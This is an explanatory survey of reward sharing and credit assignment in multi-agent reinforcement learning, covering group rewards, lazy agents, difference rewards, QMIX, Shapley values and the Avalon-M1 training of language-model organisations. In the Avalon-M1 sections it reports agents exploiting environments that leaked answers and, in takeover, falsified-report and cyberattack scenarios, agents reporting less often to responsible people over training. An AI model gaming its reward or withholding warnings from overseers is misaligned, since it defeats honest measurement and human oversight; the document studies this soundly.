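Hughes and colleagues dismissed a group reward as ineffective and left it out of their comparisons. Guo and colleagues' results from Clean Up are evidence against this, although they used a different version of the game and a newer algorithm. Hughes and colleagues also argued for four more specific objections in their supplement but did not test them.

They first object that a group reward assumes away the problem they wanted to explain, which is how cooperation emerges among individuals with their own interests. A common reward removes those separate interests from the start. This is a good reason for a scientist to avoid it, but a designer who controls all the agents may want to remove them.

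The second objection is that rewards an agent did nothing to earn become a bigger problem as the group grows. Suppose that each agent's return varies from episode to episode with variance σ², independently of the others. The sum of N returns then has variance Nσ², so an agent that tries out a new behaviour needs about N times as many episodes to measure its effect as precisely as it could if only one return varied. With fifty agents, it needs ten times as many episodes as with five. Real returns are rarely independent, so the exact factor will differ.

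Third, computing the total requires knowing every agent's reward, and those rewards may be private. The same objection applies to the inequity-averse agents that Hughes and colleagues proposed instead, because they could observe a running total of every other agent's recent rewards at each step. The objection matters little when one developer trains all the agents in a simulation, because the program already computes every reward.

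Their last objection is that agents trained on a group reward adapt too closely to their training partners, so they do not adapt well to large populations with a mixture of cooperative and competitive tasks. Agents trained on their own rewards also adapt to their training partners, though to a lesser degree. But agents that share a reward have never had to protect themselves, so outsiders can exploit them, as a later section discusses.

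### Plain PPO on a team reward

Many researchers shared the second objection, that a team reward is too weak a signal for separate learners, and designed special methods to work out each agent's contribution. One of the most successful was QMIX. Like VDN, it combines one value per agent into a value for the team, but it can use a more flexible function than a sum, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's.

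Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested whether such methods were necessary. They used 16 combat maps from the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit and fights an army run by the game. All agents received the same team reward. On three hard maps, IPPO won more test games than QMIX and an early version of MAPPO. IPPO won 80, 60 and 90 per cent of its games, while that version of MAPPO won 0, 9 and 80 per cent.

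Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm to see which mattered. Without PPO's limits on each update, the agents did badly on all six maps in this test, and lowering the learning rate did not restore their performance. They suggest that the limits stop an agent from overreacting while its teammates are changing. They also suggest that the many steps of a battle break a difficult act of coordination into a series of easier ones, so problems like the crate are less common there than in one-step games.

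Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, considered those results worse than QMIX's overall and limited to one benchmark. They tuned PPO and the competing methods with equal effort and compared them on StarCraft, simulated football, the card game Hanabi and a set of simple movement tasks. PPO usually matched or beat the specialised methods with a similar amount of experience. In football, where every agent received the sum of all the agents' rewards, PPO scored from corners in 66 per cent of attempts, compared with 16 per cent for QMIX.

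Hanabi gives some support to the worry about group size. Players see everyone's cards except their own and try to reach a joint score of up to 25.

| Players | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

The two methods score the same with two players, but IPPO falls behind as the group grows. Since both use the same reward, the growing gap suggests that a central estimate is more useful in larger groups. Both scores fall as players are added, which may be because the game changes with the number of players.

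These benchmarks are fully cooperative, so no agent had private interests that conflicted with the team's. The results show that separate learners can learn well from a team reward. The comparison in SocialJax shows that a team reward can also overcome a conflict of interest.

### One reward for a company of language models

In *Avalon-M1* (November 2026), Zarov, Course and colleagues at General Reasoning applied a common reward to much larger agents with much longer tasks. They trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive, plans the work and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. The copies share files, post on a message board and can read one another's full record of work. They all have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen so far.

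The training covered 147 environments, including software projects, scientific problems and simulated financial markets. It worked as follows:

1. Organisations attempt the same task 16 times.
2. For each attempt, the program adds up all the rewards that any member of the organisation earned.
3. It compares this total with the totals of the other attempts. An above-average total gives a positive score and a below-average total a negative one.
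4. It applies this one score to every piece of text that any member wrote during the attempt, making such text more or less likely in future.

The program does not estimate each member's contribution, so a specialist that wrote a useless report in a successful attempt gets the same reward as the one that solved the problem. Zarov and colleagues relied on large numbers of attempts to average out such errors, and they say it is unclear whether this would still work with hundreds of agents. The one exception is a faulty tool call, for which they penalize the turn that contained it.

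Each attempt also had a time limit, which rose from two hours to about five over the training, and only reward earned within the limit counted. Without it, an organisation that worked in parallel would have earned no more than a single agent that took much longer. Each attempt also had a limit on the number of hires, and the organisation lost reward for every position it left empty. This penalty was meant to make the model learn to work in organisations, so the number of specialists it hired during training is no evidence that a common reward by itself leads agents to form teams.

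The organisations did divide work differently, in ways that this penalty doesn't explain. The share of organisations in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. In software projects, chief executives began to hire lead engineers, who wrote much of the code while others tested it. Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in nearly 60 per cent of attempts, up from about 10 per cent. Agents get no direct reward for reviewing or helping, but under a common reward they gain as much from it as from any other work that raises the total.

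A common reward removes conflict among the agents, but it also gives them all an incentive to exploit any mistake in how the program measures the total, so that measurement still needs to be checked. Zarov and colleagues found that 60 environments revealed part of the correct answer to the agents. In one project, a program that printed "error" for every input earned three quarters of the best legitimate score. The researchers made 305 corrections to their environments during training.

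### Organisations, longer thinking and separate attempts

During training, the organisations' average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. After training, an organisation with eight hires outscored a single copy of the same model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. It did better on proofs, research and office work, and worse on two of the three coding benchmarks. Two other models, which had not had this training, scored lower on average as organisations than alone, though Zarov and colleagues note that this may be only because the tools were unfamiliar.

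An organisation of nine agents produces far more text than one, so a fair test has to allow for the extra computation. Zarov and colleagues made two such comparisons. In one, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as much as the organisation. In the other, eight agents attempted the task separately, and another copy of the model chose one of their answers. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

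| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation with eight hires | One agent, equal amount of text | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (finding facts by search) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
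| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

Most of the organisation's advantage came from doing more work. On the benchmarks where it beat the single agent, letting that agent write as much closed about four fifths of the gap. Across 14 benchmarks, the organisation was less than one point ahead of the separate attempts. It did best on tasks that agents can divide, such as those in JobBench, and lost to the separate attempts on BrowseComp-Internal, where one successful search out of eight is often enough.

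The clearer gain was in time. The single agent needed about three times as long as the organisation to reach a similar score, and the separate attempts nearly twice as long. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from the record of each run, assuming fixed processing speeds. In long tasks, coordination rose from 12 per cent of working time with a limit of one specialist to 30 per cent with a limit of eight.

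All the columns in the table come from the same trained model, so they compare ways of using the model, not ways of rewarding it. About 90 per cent of the training text came from organisations, which may have left the model less practised at working alone. Zarov and colleagues did not have enough computing power to train a single agent to the same extent for comparison. Their results show that one undivided reward is enough to train a useful organisation, but they do not show that it works better than rewarding the members separately.

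### Shared weights as a second explanation

The members' identical weights, as well as their common reward, stopped them from competing. Every update changed all the members equally, so no member's policy could spread at the expense of another's. Zarov and colleagues compare the weights to a gene pool. In Frank's model, either identical genes or an equal division of output is enough to stop members from competing. Avalon-M1 combined the two, and no experiment varied one while keeping the other fixed, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

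Results from the small games in SocialJax suggest that sharing weights is not enough to make agents cooperate. In their main comparison of individual and common rewards, Guo and colleagues used one network for all agents, and the agents with individual rewards still behaved selfishly. Giving each agent its own network produced almost identical learning curves. Sharing weights probably made little difference because training credited each action only with the reward of the agent that took it. When one copy ate the last apple in a patch, the update made all copies more likely to do the same, without counting the harm to the others against that action. But these were small networks that learned only from their game. Copies of a language model can read each other's messages and may predict that the others will reason the same way, so shared weights could matter more for them.

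A direct test would be to train the same organisation twice more, once with shared weights and separate rewards, and once with separate weights and a shared reward.

### Cooperation and reporting outside the training tasks

Zarov and colleagues also placed groups of agents in classic games of cooperation, using versions of the model saved at different points in training. In these games, the agents could keep something for themselves, which the common reward had never let them do. Cooperation did not improve uniformly:

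- In a public goods game, agents gave 81 per cent of their money to the group at training step 100, but only 31 per cent at step 150 and about half at the end. When agents could punish one another, they gave at least 94 per cent throughout.
- In a stag hunt, where at least six of eight agents must join the hunt for it to succeed, the share that joined fell from 98 to 56 per cent.
- In a fishing game, the agents stayed close to the sustainable catch at every stage and never exhausted the stock.
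- When two teams could spend tokens to harm each other, the share spent this way fell from 56 per cent to about 2, and later rose again to between 10 and 12 per cent.

In the stag hunt, agents increasingly chose the smaller but guaranteed payoff because they doubted that enough others would join. The crate poses the same difficulty, since agents would all do best by acting together but each runs a risk by acting first. The agents' written reasoning did not mention self-interest more often as training went on, so the results don't suggest that they became more selfish.

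Another test used an extreme case of unpleasant work, in which two members of a crew running out of air had to leave so that the rest could survive. Up to step 190, enough members always left in time. At step 200, in two of 30 crews, the members drew lots, but most of those chosen declined to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out.

These tests compare stages of a single training run, so they cannot show that the common reward caused the changes. They do show that an agent trained on the team's total does not necessarily cooperate more once it has its own payoff. The agent had practiced raising a shared total but not deciding whether to give something up for others.

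Three further scenarios tested what the agents did when they found a serious problem that they could report to people. In the first, they could take control from a human committee. In the second, their company wanted them to sign a falsified safety report, and in the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. At every stage of training, almost all agents refused to take part in the harmful act. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, reports to the people responsible were common at first, then became rare and stayed rare. In the safety report scenario, reporting fell and later recovered.

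Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training did not reward them for contacting anyone outside the organisation, but they did not test this explanation. It would fit a common reward, which sums only the members' rewards. A warning to an outsider takes time and adds nothing to the total unless the designer assigns it a value.

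## Finding idle agents and giving credit where it is due

Under a common reward, an agent gains nothing by idling, yet some agents still learn to do very little. These lazy agents differ from free riders, which earn more by idling, as two agents did in the water-supply example. A lazy agent has learned badly, so the designer has to improve the signal it learns from.

The underlying problem is credit assignment, which means working out which agent's action, or which earlier action, produced a reward. Most of the methods below try to identify the agent. Inequity aversion, covered in a later section, can also help identify the earlier action.

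### How an agent learns to do little

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a single team reward and named the lazy-agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Once one agent learns something useful, the other's clumsy attempts get in the way and lower the team's reward, so training makes those attempts rarer. They compare this to two footballers who learn from their team's goal count. If one is the better scorer, the weaker player's shots produce fewer goals on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

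Suppose the weaker player scores from 5 per cent of its shots, while passing to its teammate leads to a goal 15 per cent of the time. Learning favours the action that currently earns the team more goals on average, so the weaker player learns to pass and hardly ever practises shooting. With practice it might have scored from 20 per cent of its shots, which would have been better than passing.

Sunehag and colleagues saw this happen even with a central learner, a single network that chose both agents' actions. Separate learners have a further problem, spurious rewards. An agent that sees only its own surroundings may receive a reward because a teammate delivered an object out of sight. If the agent was turning in circles at the time, the update makes turning in circles more likely. These coincidences average out over many episodes, but until then they can hide the effect of the agent's useful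 actions.

### Noise from teammates

These accidents become a bigger problem as the group grows. Suppose an agent has an action that raises the team's total by 1 per episode. If each agent's contribution has a standard deviation of 5, the total for N agents has a variance of 25N, by the rule in the previous section. If the agent takes the action in *n* episodes and leaves it out in another *n*, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(50N/*n*). For the true effect of 1 to be twice the standard error, *n* must be 200N.

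| Agents | Episodes needed with the action, and again without it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 400 |
| 10 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 |

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the corresponding approximation for the variance of an agent's policy update as σ²<sub>self</sub> + (N − 1)σ²<sub>others</sub>, where N is the number of agents. The first term comes from the agent's own experimenting and the second from everyone else's. They confirmed in a small congestion game that the variance grows with N.

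### Difference rewards

A difference reward subtracts from the team's reward whatever the team would have earned without the agent:

D<sub>i</sub> = G(all agents) − G(all agents except *i*)

Suppose three agents inspect sites A, B and C, which are worth 10, 4 and 3 to the team. A second visitor to a site adds nothing. Agents 1 and 2 both go to A, agent 3 goes to B, and the team earns 14. Without agent 1 the team would still earn 14, so agent 1's difference reward is zero, and so is agent 2's. Without agent 3 the team would earn 10, so agent 3's difference reward is 4. Under the common reward, agents 1 and 2 would each have received 14.

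If agent 1 goes to C instead, the team earns 17, which is 3 more than before, and agent 1's difference reward also rises by 3, from 0 to 3. The two changes always match because the subtracted term leaves agent 1 out, so nothing agent 1 does can alter it. An agent can therefore raise its difference reward only by raising the team's reward, and it gains nothing by spoiling a teammate's work. Agent 2 benefits from the move as well, because it is now the only agent at A and its difference reward rises from 0 to 10. The total of the three difference rewards is not fixed, and here it rises from 4 to 17.

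A developer who ranked agents by these credits would bring competition back. Agent 1 has the lowest credit after its move to C. If it returned to A, both its credit and agent 2's would fall to zero, tying the two.

To calculate an agent's difference reward, the designer must work out what would have happened without that agent. This is easy for the sites, but in a game of 1,000 steps, removing one agent would change what the others see and do. The designer then needs a simulator and an extra run for each agent.

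### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves a general version of this result. A policy-gradient method makes the action an agent took more likely, in proportion to the signal the agent received. If the signal were the same whatever the agent did, these changes would cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one. A designer can therefore subtract from the common reward any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action, without changing the average update. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the same result, treating the common reward as the case where the baseline is zero.

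Individual credit of this kind can therefore help only by reducing noise. It does not help the weaker footballer, whose shots do earn the team less at present, so the difference reward is also 0.10 higher for passing than for shooting. It also does not get the two agents in the previous section to lift their crate, because an agent that lifts alone still lowers the team's reward by 5. These agents need more practice or a better way of exploring.

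### Counterfactual baselines

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares an agent's action with its own usual behaviour instead of with its absence:

A<sub>i</sub> = Q(s, a) − Σ<sub>a′</sub> π<sub>i</sub>(a′) Q(s, (a<sub>−i</sub>, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted team return when the agents take the joint action *a* in state *s*. The sum is over every action *a′* that agent *i* could have taken, weighted by its probability π<sub>i</sub>(a′), with the other agents' actions a<sub>−i</sub> held fixed.

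If agent 1 chooses A and C equally often while the others stay where they are, its baseline is halfway between 14 and 17, or 15.5. Going to A then gives it a credit of −1.5 and going to C gives it +1.5, so the gap is still 3.

COMA replaces the simulator with a critic, a network that learns to predict the team's return from the joint action. Ten agents with eight actions each have more than a billion joint actions, so the critic has to estimate the value of most of them without having seen them tried. Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis shows that if the program subtracts a predicted baseline from the reward that the team actually received, errors in the baseline add noise but leave the average update correct. COMA uses the critic to predict both the baseline and the reward, and an error in the predicted reward can push the agent towards the wrong action. Language models pose another difficulty,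 because no program can go through every text that an agent might have written.

### Value decomposition

Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, need neither a simulator nor individual rewards. The program trains a sum of one term per agent to predict the team's return:

Q<sub>team</sub> ≈ Q<sub>1</sub>(h<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) + … + Q<sub>N</sub>(h<sub>N</sub>, a<sub>N</sub>)

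where h<sub>i</sub> is what agent *i* has observed so far. An agent's term depends only on its own observations and action, so it can hardly predict a reward that a teammate earned out of sight. Each agent's best choice by its own term also maximises the sum.

"Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning" estimates the team's value as a sum of terms, one for each agent. It compares versions of this method with independent and centralized learners on seven two-agent tasks, with ten training runs each. The value-decomposition agents did much better than both. In one task, Fetch, the agents earn 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for bringing it back. Each agent's term mostly rose before that agent's own pick-ups and deliveries, even though every reward went to the team as a whole.

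The lazy agent still appeared in the version of Fetch where both agents had to use a single corridor. It disappeared when the agents shared weights, and when a label identifying each agent's role was added, they learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights may have helped because whatever the active agent learns also improves the idle one. But it caused difficulties in Checkers, where the team earned a reward of 10 if one agent ate an apple and 1 if the other did.

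The crate example shows why a sum of per-agent terms fails when the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. The shared reward is 10 if both agents lift, −5 if only one lifts and 0 if neither does. A sum could fit these rewards exactly only if the rewards for both lifting and neither lifting had the same total as the rewards for the two cases where one agent lifts, but the totals are 10 and −10. If each agent lifts one time in ten, the best-fitting term for lifting is 3 points lower than the one for waiting.

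QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function *f*:

Q<sub>team</sub> = f(Q<sub>1</sub>, …, Q<sub>N</sub>; s), with ∂Q<sub>team</sub>/∂Q<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 for every agent

Under this condition, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, so each agent can still choose its own action. The function can give an agent's term more weight in some states than in others, but the agent's ranking of its actions has to hold whatever its teammates do. Lifting the crate is better than waiting only if the other agent lifts, so QMIX cannot represent this task correctly either.

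The results of Sunehag and colleagues also do not show that separate learners need value decomposition. Their independent agents used Q-learning, and independent PPO agents later matched value-decomposition methods on a plain team reward in StarCraft.

### Shapley values

The difference reward gives both duplicates at site A nothing, although the team would lose 10 if both were missing. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by considering every group that an agent could join:

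φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers all groups S that do not contain agent *i*, and v(S) is what S would earn by itself. The Shapley value is the agent's average contribution when the agents join one by one in random order. At site A, agent 1 adds 10 if it joins before agent 2 and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 5. Agent 2's value is also 5 and agent 3's is 4, so the three values add up to the 14 that the team earns.

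Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose training language-model teams by using Shapley values to divide the team's reward among the agents. They call this division fair because agents with equal contributions get equal credit, agents that make no difference get none, and the credits add up to the whole reward. They also argue that it prevents competition, since duplicating a teammate's work earns almost nothing, but the sites are a counterexample to this.

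| Signal to agent 1 | Goes to A | Goes to C | Change from moving to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common reward | 14 | 17 | +3 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| COMA | −1.5 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 3 | −2 |

An agent that learns from its Shapley value stays at A, where it takes half of agent 2's credit, and the team misses the reward of 3 at site C. Because the credits must add up to the team's reward, an agent can gain by increasing its share, as in Frank's model without policing.

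Ben-Gal and Tong's theory explains the reversal. When v(S) is defined by removing the agents outside S, the theory guarantees a correct average update only for the comparison between the full team and the team without one agent. If those agents instead stay in the team and draw new actions from their current policies, every comparison gives the correct average update, and so does the Shapley value.

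The amount of computation is another obstacle. Ten agents form 1,024 possible groups and twenty form more than a million, so in practice designers have to approximate. Yang and colleagues do not test their proposal in experiments.

### Rewarding only the agent that finished the job

The simplest way to assign individual credit is to reward the agent whose work the team used. Ben-Gal and Tong analyse this rule for a router, a program that picks one of several agents' answers. Suppose two agents both answer correctly, and the router picks agent 1 in 80 per cent of cases and agent 2 in the rest. Agent 1 contributes nothing, since agent 2 would have been right anyway, but it receives an average reward of 0.8. They prove that under this rule each agent maximises its own reward from being picked, and that the resulting error equals the reward it takes from its competitors.

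Giving credit only to the agent that acts can also discourage preparatory work. In a two-agent cooking task in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), one agent supplied ingredients and the other placed them. The agents learned to cooperate when both received credit for the placing. When only the agent that placed the ingredients received credit, the return fell by more than 65 points, to 0.4.

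### Whether individual credit improves learning

Ben-Gal and Tong tested their theory on small language models that answered school mathematics problems, with a router choosing which answer to submit. Before training, they compared the noise in one agent's updates under an estimated removal credit (a difference reward) and under the common reward. Updates under the removal credit were 0.41 times as noisy as those under the common reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six, and 0.09 times with nine.

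The less noisy signals did not improve training with three agents. With nine, copies of an agent trained on the removal credit beat copies trained on the common reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At a learning rate of 0.00002, four of ten copies trained on the common reward ended clearly worse than they started, while none trained on the removal credit did. These results support the arithmetic about group size, although the nine agents did not interact with one another as members of a real team would.

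Estimated credit can also be worse than none. In another experiment, the router had learned which agents to prefer. The program received the reward only for the answer the router picked, and it corrected for this by dividing by the probability of that pick. As the router's preferences strengthened, some of these probabilities became very small, and the estimated credit became 15 times as noisy as the common reward. The exact contribution would have been less noisy than the common reward throughout.

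Designers can also accept the noise and train on more attempts, as Zarov and colleagues did with Avalon-M1. Individual credit is most likely to be worth the effort when the group is large, attempts take a lot of time or compute, and the designer can calculate the counterfactual accurately.

### Local rewards and dependence graphs

In games such as Harvest, the environment already provides a separate reward for each agent. Le and Ta (2026) point out in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* that adding these rewards together and then trying to separate them again wastes information. In a foraging game, they compared a common reward with local rewards, where each agent learns only from its own. The common reward worked in both scenarios. Local rewards could be faster with many agents but could also lead to poor results where agents had to cooperate.

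Their method counts a teammate's reward only from the moment when the agent could have affected it. A dependence graph records which agents can influence which others at each step. From it the program finds T<sub>ji</sub>, the number of steps before an action by agent *j* can reach agent *i*. The credit for agent *j*'s action at step *t* is then

Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>k ≥ t + T<sub>ji</sub></sub> γ<sup>k−t</sup> r<sub>i</sub>(k)

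Suppose two robots work in separate halls and cannot meet for 30 steps. The first robot's current action cannot change what the second earns during those steps, so the program leaves those rewards out of the first robot's update. From step 30 on, it counts the second robot's rewards in full. Omitting the earlier rewards works like subtracting a baseline, so the average update still follows the team's total reward.

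If no agent affects another, each learns only from its own reward, and Le and Ta's upper limit on the experience needed falls by a factor of N. The method gives no such reduction when every agent affects every other at once, because it is then the same as a common reward. It also depends on a correct graph, which the designer must supply or the program must learn. In Harvest, for example, an agent that strips a patch harms whoever comes there later, even if the two never meet. A graph that missed this link would bring back the selfish behaviour that the common reward had removed.

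Yang and Liu use a different kind of knowledge, the equations that engineers often have for an efficient state of systems such as data centres and power grids. These might describe, for example, how evenly to spread the load over the servers. The program calculates whether each agent's action moves the system towards that state and adds the result to the agent's learning signal. Training converged within ten episodes on average with up to 1,500 agents. Nobody has such equations for a game like Cleanup.

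### A lazy agent in a pair of language models

Zarov and colleagues observe that few researchers train every member of a language-model team on an unmodified shared reward. Most either estimate each member's contribution or train only the member that does the planning.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied two LLM agents that solve mathematics problems together. One agent plans and monitors the work, and the other carries out the reasoning. They take turns, share weights, and receive the same reward for the final answer. After training with an existing method called ReMA, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or repeated what the planner had said.

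Each agent's influence was measured by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and recording how much the prediction of the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. The score on a set of 500 problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, only three problems, so nobody could have told from the score alone that one agent had stopped contributing. Telling the agents not to give trivial answers raised the score to 75.6 per cent.

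Zhang and colleagues traced part of the cause to a detail of the training formula, which divides each attempt's learning signal by its number of turns. Suppose two attempts both reach the right answer and score +1, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn of the short attempt gets a push of 1/2 and each turn of the long one 1/6. The model therefore learns to finish in few turns, and early in training the attempts with a lazy agent were the shorter ones. (They say that wrong short attempts also get a smaller penalty. By their own formula the penalty is larger, so the bias towards few turns comes only from successful attempts.)

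Their method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

1. It stops dividing by the number of turns.
2. It adds a credit for influence. The program removes a message, measures how the probability of the next message changes, and averages the result over messages with nearly the same meaning.
3. It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards this when it makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

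| Average over seven benchmarks (%) | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

With Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence grew during training. Removing any one of its three changes lowered the smaller model's score on a set of olympiad problems. The model scored 52.3 per cent with all three, 47.9 with the division by turns restored, 45.3 without the credit for influence and 50.6 without restarts.

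Influence is a weaker basis for credit than a difference reward, because a message can change what a teammate writes next without improving the answer. Dr. MAMR gives influence a small weight beside the reward for the final answer, which limits this risk. (The printed formula subtracts the two probabilities in the order that makes an influential message's score negative, so anyone rebuilding the method should check the sign.)

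### SHARP and Kimi

In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner that hands out subtasks to workers with search tools. The planner and workers were all copies of one model with eight billion parameters. Their method, SHARP, gives each agent a weighted sum of the team's result, a reward for valid tool calls and an individual credit. A worker's credit is a difference reward, although the method's name refers to Shapley values. To compute this credit, the program masks the worker's part of the record and checks whether the final answer is still correct.

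SHARP averaged 32.6 per cent over four benchmarks. The best competing method, which gave all agents the team's result, averaged 30.8, and a single trained agent averaged 27.9. On one benchmark, crediting only the planner raised accuracy from 47.0 to 47.6, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0, and crediting both raised it to 50.8.

Training with SHARP raised the share of workers that helped the team from 11.0 to 13.0 per cent and lowered the share that harmed it from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent. This leaves more than 80 per cent whose removal made no difference. Some were probably idle, but others may have done good work that another worker duplicated, like the two agents at site A.

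The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. This could discourage the planner from assigning backup workers. If two workers independently find the fact the answer depends on, removing either one doesn't change the answer, so the planner gets no credit for them. It does get credit when only one worker looks for the fact, even though the team is then more likely to fail.

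The Chinese company Moonshot avoided most of these questions in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) by training only the orchestrator, the agent that creates subagents and assigns their tasks. It kept the subagents frozen because, it says, credit among agents is ambiguous and training them all together is unstable. According to Kimi's announcement, the system can run up to 100 subagents and finish up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

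Freezing subagents prevents them from becoming lazy through training, but also from learning to work together better. Assigning credit is still a problem for the orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) notes that the final result does not reveal which of the orchestrator's decisions to create a subagent were useful. Only one of the 84 works it surveys explicitly estimates what would have happened without a particular message.

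### Checking a trained team for idle agents

The team's reward alone cannot reveal an idle agent. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that two teams can have the same distribution of rewards even though an agent's actions have an effect in only one of them. Records that pair each reward with the agents' actions can show the difference, and so can experiments on the team.

The most direct way to check whether an agent contributes is to remove it and run the team again from the same starting conditions. Another is to keep the agent but have it act at random. Using both checks is more informative than using either alone.

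| Team's return without the agent | Team's return when it acts at random | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The agent is idle, or others duplicate its work |
| Unchanged | Lower | The agent has learned to stay out of the way, or others duplicate its work and its mistakes would do harm |
| Lower | Unchanged | The agent's presence matters, but its choices do not |
| Lower | Lower | The agent contributes |

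The evaluator can find duplicates by removing agents in pairs. Removing agent 1 or agent 2 alone from site A doesn't change the team's reward, but removing both lowers it by 10.

When the agents are language models, the evaluator also has to decide what happens to the rest of the conversation after an agent is removed. Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the record up to the removed agent's first message, then having the other agents write new messages from there. SHARP's masking keeps the other agents' existing messages, which takes less compute, but those messages may still contain information from the masked agent.

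A third check is to measure each agent's contribution regularly during training, using a difference reward or, if that takes too much computation, the agent's influence on the next message. In the mathematics pair, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly before it declined, so a single early measurement would have looked reassuring.

None of these checks shows whether the idle agent could have done more. If a team of five has only three sites to work at, and each site needs one agent, two agents will have nothing useful to do. To test whether an idle agent could have contributed, the evaluator can keep the other agents fixed and train a new agent in its place. If the team's return rises, the first agent had failed to learn something useful. If it doesn't, the team may have no use for another agent, or the others may have to change their behaviour before another agent can help.

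## Sharing only part of the reward

Under a common reward, an apple that a teammate eats counts as much as one the agent eats itself. This makes the effect of the agent's own actions hard to detect. An agent that keeps more of its own reward gets a clearer signal, but it also has more to gain from actions that harm the others. Designers who share only part of the reward look for a level of sharing at which agents still benefit from cooperating and can still learn what their own actions achieve.

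### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

In reward exchange, each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent *i* then receives

r′<sub>i</sub> = s r<sub>i</sub> + [(1 − s) / (n − 1)] × Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> r<sub>j</sub>

At s = 1, every agent keeps all of its own reward and is selfish. At s = 1/n, every agent receives the average reward, which is the common reward. The exchange only redistributes reward among the agents, so it doesn't change the collective return.

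In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, defecting adds 1 to a player's own reward, and cooperating adds 3 to the other player's. With reward exchange, a defector keeps a fraction *s* of its extra 1, while a cooperator receives a fraction 1 − *s* of the other player's extra 3. A player therefore gets more reward by cooperating when 3(1 − *s*) > *s*, or *s* < 3/4.

| Own move | Other's move | Payoff at s = 1 | Payoff at s = 0.75 | Payoff at s = 0.6 |
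|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Willis and colleagues call this limit the self-interest level, s*. It is the largest share that agents can keep while each still does at least as well by cooperating, whatever the others do. At exactly 3/4 the agents are indifferent, so in practice they have to keep slightly less.

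The same calculation works for any group. If defecting gains an agent *g* and costs the others *L* in total, cooperation pays when

s < L / (L + (n − 1) g)

The self-interest level is the smallest value of this limit across all the situations in which an agent would gain by defecting. In the water-supply example, an agent that refuses to be the first, fourth or fifth helper saves 3 apples and loses 1, so it gains 2, while the other four lose 1 each. The limit is 4 / (4 + 4 × 2), or one third. If the agents kept half their rewards, the group could still get stuck with no helpers or settle at three, as if they shared nothing. Sharing more may therefore bring no improvement until *s* drops below the self-interest level.

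### Who shares with whom

Willis and colleagues extended the Prisoner's Dilemma to three players in two ways. In both, defecting still earns a player 1. In the symmetrical game, cooperating gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. In the cyclical game, it gives 3 to the next player in a circle and nothing to the remaining player.

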